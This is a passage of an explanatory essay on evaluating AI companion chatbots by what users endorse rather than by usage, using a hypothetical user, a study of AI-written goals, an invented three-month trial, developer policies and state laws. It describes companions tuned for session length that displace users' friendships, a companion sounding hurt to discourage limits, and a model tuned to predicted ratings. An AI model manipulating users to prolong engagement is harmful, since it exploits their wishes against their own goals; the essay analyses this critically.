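The company behind Paul's companion could have asked him before his first conversation what he wanted to change in his life, and three months later whether he had changed it. It would have learned more from his answers than from the length of his sessions. It could also use several other measures that reflect what he endorses better than usage does, though all of them can mislead.

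### Alternatives to counting use

A company could ask for ratings a few days after a conversation. A thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation records how a reply felt at that moment. If the app asks Paul on Thursday about Monday's conversation, his mood has passed and he may know how Monday's advice turned out. But he may have forgotten most of what the companion said, and users who have left the app won't answer. One rating is also very little to train on. If Paul and the companion exchanged 200 messages that week, the company can't tell which ones led to the rating. It would probably train a second model to predict ratings and tune the companion to raise the predicted ratings. Meta did this and ended up with a version that scored well but that people used less.

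Asking whether the time was well spent comes closer to measuring endorsement, because Paul has to compare the evening with something else. But his answer depends on the comparison, and most conversations look good next to an evening of television. He may also approve of each one without considering that he spent 22 evenings this way last month. The app could show him that total and ask whether he would like next month to look the same. Even then, his answer might reflect guilt more than a considered view if he says no only because he thinks a grown man shouldn't be talking to a chatbot.

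If users state goals in advance, the company can check what loneliness scores miss, such as whether someone kept going to her evening classes. But a simple check would record a failure even if Paul had dropped his goal for good reason, so the company also has to ask whether he still wants what he wrote down and, if not, what changed his mind. People may also write down goals they think they ought to have. Nadia, who dates because her parents expect her to marry, might write that she wants a husband. A companion that kept her dating would then score well for helping her do something she doesn't want.

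Alberts recommends checking whether people keep up a behaviour after an app reduces or removes its support. This is a good test of an exercise app, because researchers can keep counting steps. Taking Paul's companion away for a month might show whether the conversations had made him better at calling people, but he might call a friend only because he missed the companion. Removing companions would also upset some users. Some dependence is also harmless. Glasses are useful even though the people who wear them see no better after taking them off.

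The company could also let Paul set a limit, say two evenings a week, and count any use beyond it against the version of the companion he has. This relies on his judgement at a time when he isn't tempted. Most participants in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits when offered them. But a limit reveals only the overuse a person recognises. If Paul comes to believe that old friends are overrated, he won't set one. The company could also discourage limits by hiding the setting or letting the companion sound hurt when he sets one.

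### Goals written by an AI

Many people would struggle to state a goal on the spot, and a companion could easily write one for them. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI does this. They recruited 470 US adults who had not made New Year's resolutions and had them write at least 100 words about their past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while the others retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

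| | Own goals | AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| How specific, measurable and otherwise well formed the goals were (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals were better written, but people cared less about them and acted on them less. The last row is based on self-reports from the 332 people who answered the follow-up. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their abilities than among confident people, and the less confident group may be the most likely to want help.

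Chi and colleagues attribute much of this to weaker ownership, since people had not done the thinking that makes a goal feel like theirs. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the model may often have guessed wrong about what people wanted. The reflection instructions deliberately avoided mentioning goals, so the model had to guess from what people wrote about their year. People who wrote their own goals could also choose things they were already planning to do. Ownership statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in whether people acted, but the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

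On either explanation, a company should be careful about letting a companion write the goals that the company will later use to judge it. If Paul makes no progress on a goal the AI wrote, the reason may be that he never wanted it. The company would also have an incentive to suggest goals that are easy to meet with its product, such as having a meaningful conversation every evening. Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft, the AI suggest changes, and the tool then ask whether the result feels like the user's own goal. This seems sensible, though they did not test it.

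### A test of two versions

Suppose a company asks new users to write down one thing they would like to change in the next three months, and selects those who mention friends. Paul writes that he wants his old friends back and that dinner with one of them would count as progress. The company then randomly assigns these users to three groups. The first gets version A, tuned for session length and return visits. The second gets version B, tuned for delayed ratings and for staying within the limits users set. Version B also remembers the user's goal and lets conversations end. The third group waits three months before getting a companion. Without this group, the company could learn that B does better than A, but not whether either version harms users' friendships.

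All three groups write down a goal, because doing so may help by itself. Chi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schimpf and colleagues in which an AI coach helped people make progress on career goals, but no more than a written questionnaire that prompted similar reflection.

After one week, the company records how often people used the companion, how much they enjoyed a few randomly chosen conversations, and whether they had contacted a friend. At three months, it repeats these questions and asks whom they have seen and whether they still want their friends back. It then shows users their own record, with the evenings they spent on the app and the friends they saw, and asks whether they would choose the same again. The company has to put these questions to people who stopped using the companion as well. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

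| | Version A | Version B | No companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One week** | | | |
| Evenings of use per week | 4 | 3 | – |
| Enjoyment (0–100) | 78 | 72 | – |
| Contacted a friend | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| **Three months** | | | |
| Evenings of use per week | 4 | 2 | – |
| Enjoyment (0–100) | 74 | 71 | – |
| Still want their friends back | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Saw a friend in the past month | 30% | 41% | 40% |
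| Would choose the same again | 35% | 70% | – |

Version A looks better after a week, so a company that tested each version for only a week, as Meta did, would probably release it. By three months, its users still enjoy the conversations and still want their friends back, but fewer of them have seen a friend than in the group without a companion. Most would not make the same choice again. They enjoy the companion but don't endorse how they use it, and it has displaced a goal they do endorse.

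Other results would need other explanations. If 80% of version A's users would choose the same again after seeing their record, many of them may have come to value the companion for itself. If only 60% still wanted their friends back, some would have lost their commitment to the goal, and the company would have to read their reasons to find out whether they had learned something about their friends or had just stopped calling them. If enjoyment had fallen to 50 while people still used the companion four evenings a week, they might want it without liking it. If 40% had seen a friend, as in the group without a companion, version A would not have displaced this goal on average, even if many users regretted their evenings with it.

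To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, the company would need answers from about 360 people in each group at three months. Chi and colleagues lost 29% of their participants in two weeks, so the company might have to start with twice as many. The live test of the mental health chatbot Ash was several times larger, so a company could manage a test of this size. Waiting three months for every result would be harder. The company could run the full test occasionally and look for first-week answers, such as delayed ratings, that predict what people say at three months.

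### When falling use means success

In the invented results, people used version B half as much as version A by the third month, and B was the better companion. Alberts proposes judging behaviour-change apps this way. If people use an app less because they can now manage the behaviour themselves, the app has worked, and continued heavy use may be a sign of dependence. Support should therefore decrease as people become more capable. For example, a language app could gradually recommend films, books and communities where its users can practise, instead of awarding them gold stars. Paul's companion might rehearse a phone call with him in the first month, ask how his calls went in the second, and leave it to him to bring them up by the third.

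Alberts recognises that most companies make money from continued use, and suggests that they rely less on advertising and more on subscriptions that include a "graduation" phase. With a subscription, the company no longer earns more from each extra minute of use, but it still earns more the longer Paul stays a customer. At $10 a month, he brings in $40 if he graduates after four months and $240 if he stays for two years. To make up the difference, the company would have to charge more at the start or hope that people who graduate recommend it to others.

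Falling use is also ambiguous, because people use a product less when they get bored with it or give up on their goal. Version B's figures count as success only because its users were seeing their friends. Alberts's argument is about apps with a target behaviour, and it does not apply to users who want the companion for its own sake. They have no goal that would make the companion unnecessary once they met it, so a companion that gradually withdrew would serve them badly.

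### What developers say they aim for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it, but one who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

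This seems the right standard, and it avoids treating all reliance as harmful. But it is hard to apply within a conversation. Unless Paul mentions his friends, Claude has little basis for judging whether he would endorse another evening of talk. The document also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the Anthropic reward model they tested did little to discourage replies that took over users' decisions, which is one reason for caution.

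OpenAI similarly writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Alberts would agree. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who used ChatGPT the way Paul uses his companion would do well on both measures, because he comes for a chat, gets one, and returns the next day. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These may help someone who has lost track of time, but Paul's difficulty is how many evenings he spends with his companion.

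OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closer to measuring displacement. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and it considers reliance worrying when someone seems attached only to the model at the expense of their relationships with people, their well-being or their duties. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment. On a set of difficult conversations about reliance, automated graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's behaviour acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version.

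That is a large improvement in the model's replies, but the graders did not see what users did next. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, because the experts who rated replies on reliance and other mental health topics agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, the model tells a user who prefers talking to it that it is there to add to what they get from other people, and asks why talking to it feels easier. The question might help the user think about their friendships, or it might just keep them talking. A three-month test could show which happens more often.

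OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep this commitment, OpenAI has to distinguish beneficial time from non-beneficial time. If it counts enjoyment as the benefit, all of Paul's evenings will count as beneficial.

### What the law requires

Companion laws mostly deal with disclosure and suicide risk. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* reports that New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human,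 and it requires companies to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. Neither law restricts tuning for engagement. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes laws in Oregon and Washington that restrict some engagement techniques for minors from January 2027. Oregon's covers variable rewards meant to maximise engagement and replies that make a user feel guilty for leaving, and Washington's also covers excessive praise meant to prolong use. In June 2026, New York's legislature sent the governor another bill on minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the bill covers replies that put engagement ahead of a companion's safety guardrails. None of these measures would stop a company from training an adult's companion on session length.

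### Who decides which wish is the reflective one

Paul is an adult and can spend his evenings as he likes. If a company tunes his companion to serve his "endorsed" goals, it seems to have decided that wanting his friends back reflects the real Paul and opening the app does not. Laws raise the same worry. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the state bills as trying "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", and many people would not want a legislature to decide that for them.

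One reply is that Paul decides. In the test, he wrote the goal himself, and he would say whether he wanted more evenings like those of the last three months, while the company only asked. This works well until his answers conflict. If he says in January that he wants his friends back and sincerely says in December that he doesn't, the company has to choose which answer to count.

The company may not need to use the same answer for every purpose. When the companion talks to Paul in December, it should generally go by what he wants then, because overruling an adult's sincere view takes better evidence than a company is likely to have. When the company evaluates its product, it should not count his change of mind as a success until it knows how the change came about. Otherwise, it would be rewarding the companion for talking users out of their goals, and could train the next version to do the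 same.

Another reply is that tuning for engagement also favours some of Paul's wishes, the ones he acts on at eleven at night. A critic could answer that following people's choices is still more respectful than second-guessing them. That would be a good answer if the company only followed Paul's choices, but it also influences them by sending the reply most likely to keep him talking.

How the companion acts on the goal also matters. It would be overruling Paul if it refused to chat until he had called someone, but not if it mentioned his friends once a week at his request and stopped when he told it to. Self-determination theory gives a practical reason to prefer the reminders, since a companion that nagged like Paul's sister might get only a few reluctant calls out of him before he switched to another app. A limit could work similarly if he could change it whenever he liked, with changes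 taking effect the next day. He would then be bound only by what he had decided the day before.

Developers are aware of the risk of paternalism. Askell and colleagues describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions partly because it does not want to judge morality for everyone. Asking users what they want partly addresses both concerns, but it doesn't remove the risk. If Nadia writes that she wants to marry and the companion holds her to it, it will be enforcing her parents' wishes. The company could ask whether she would still want to marry if nobody else would ever know. It also has to accept the answer of a user who says he has enough friends and just wants someone to talk to at night.
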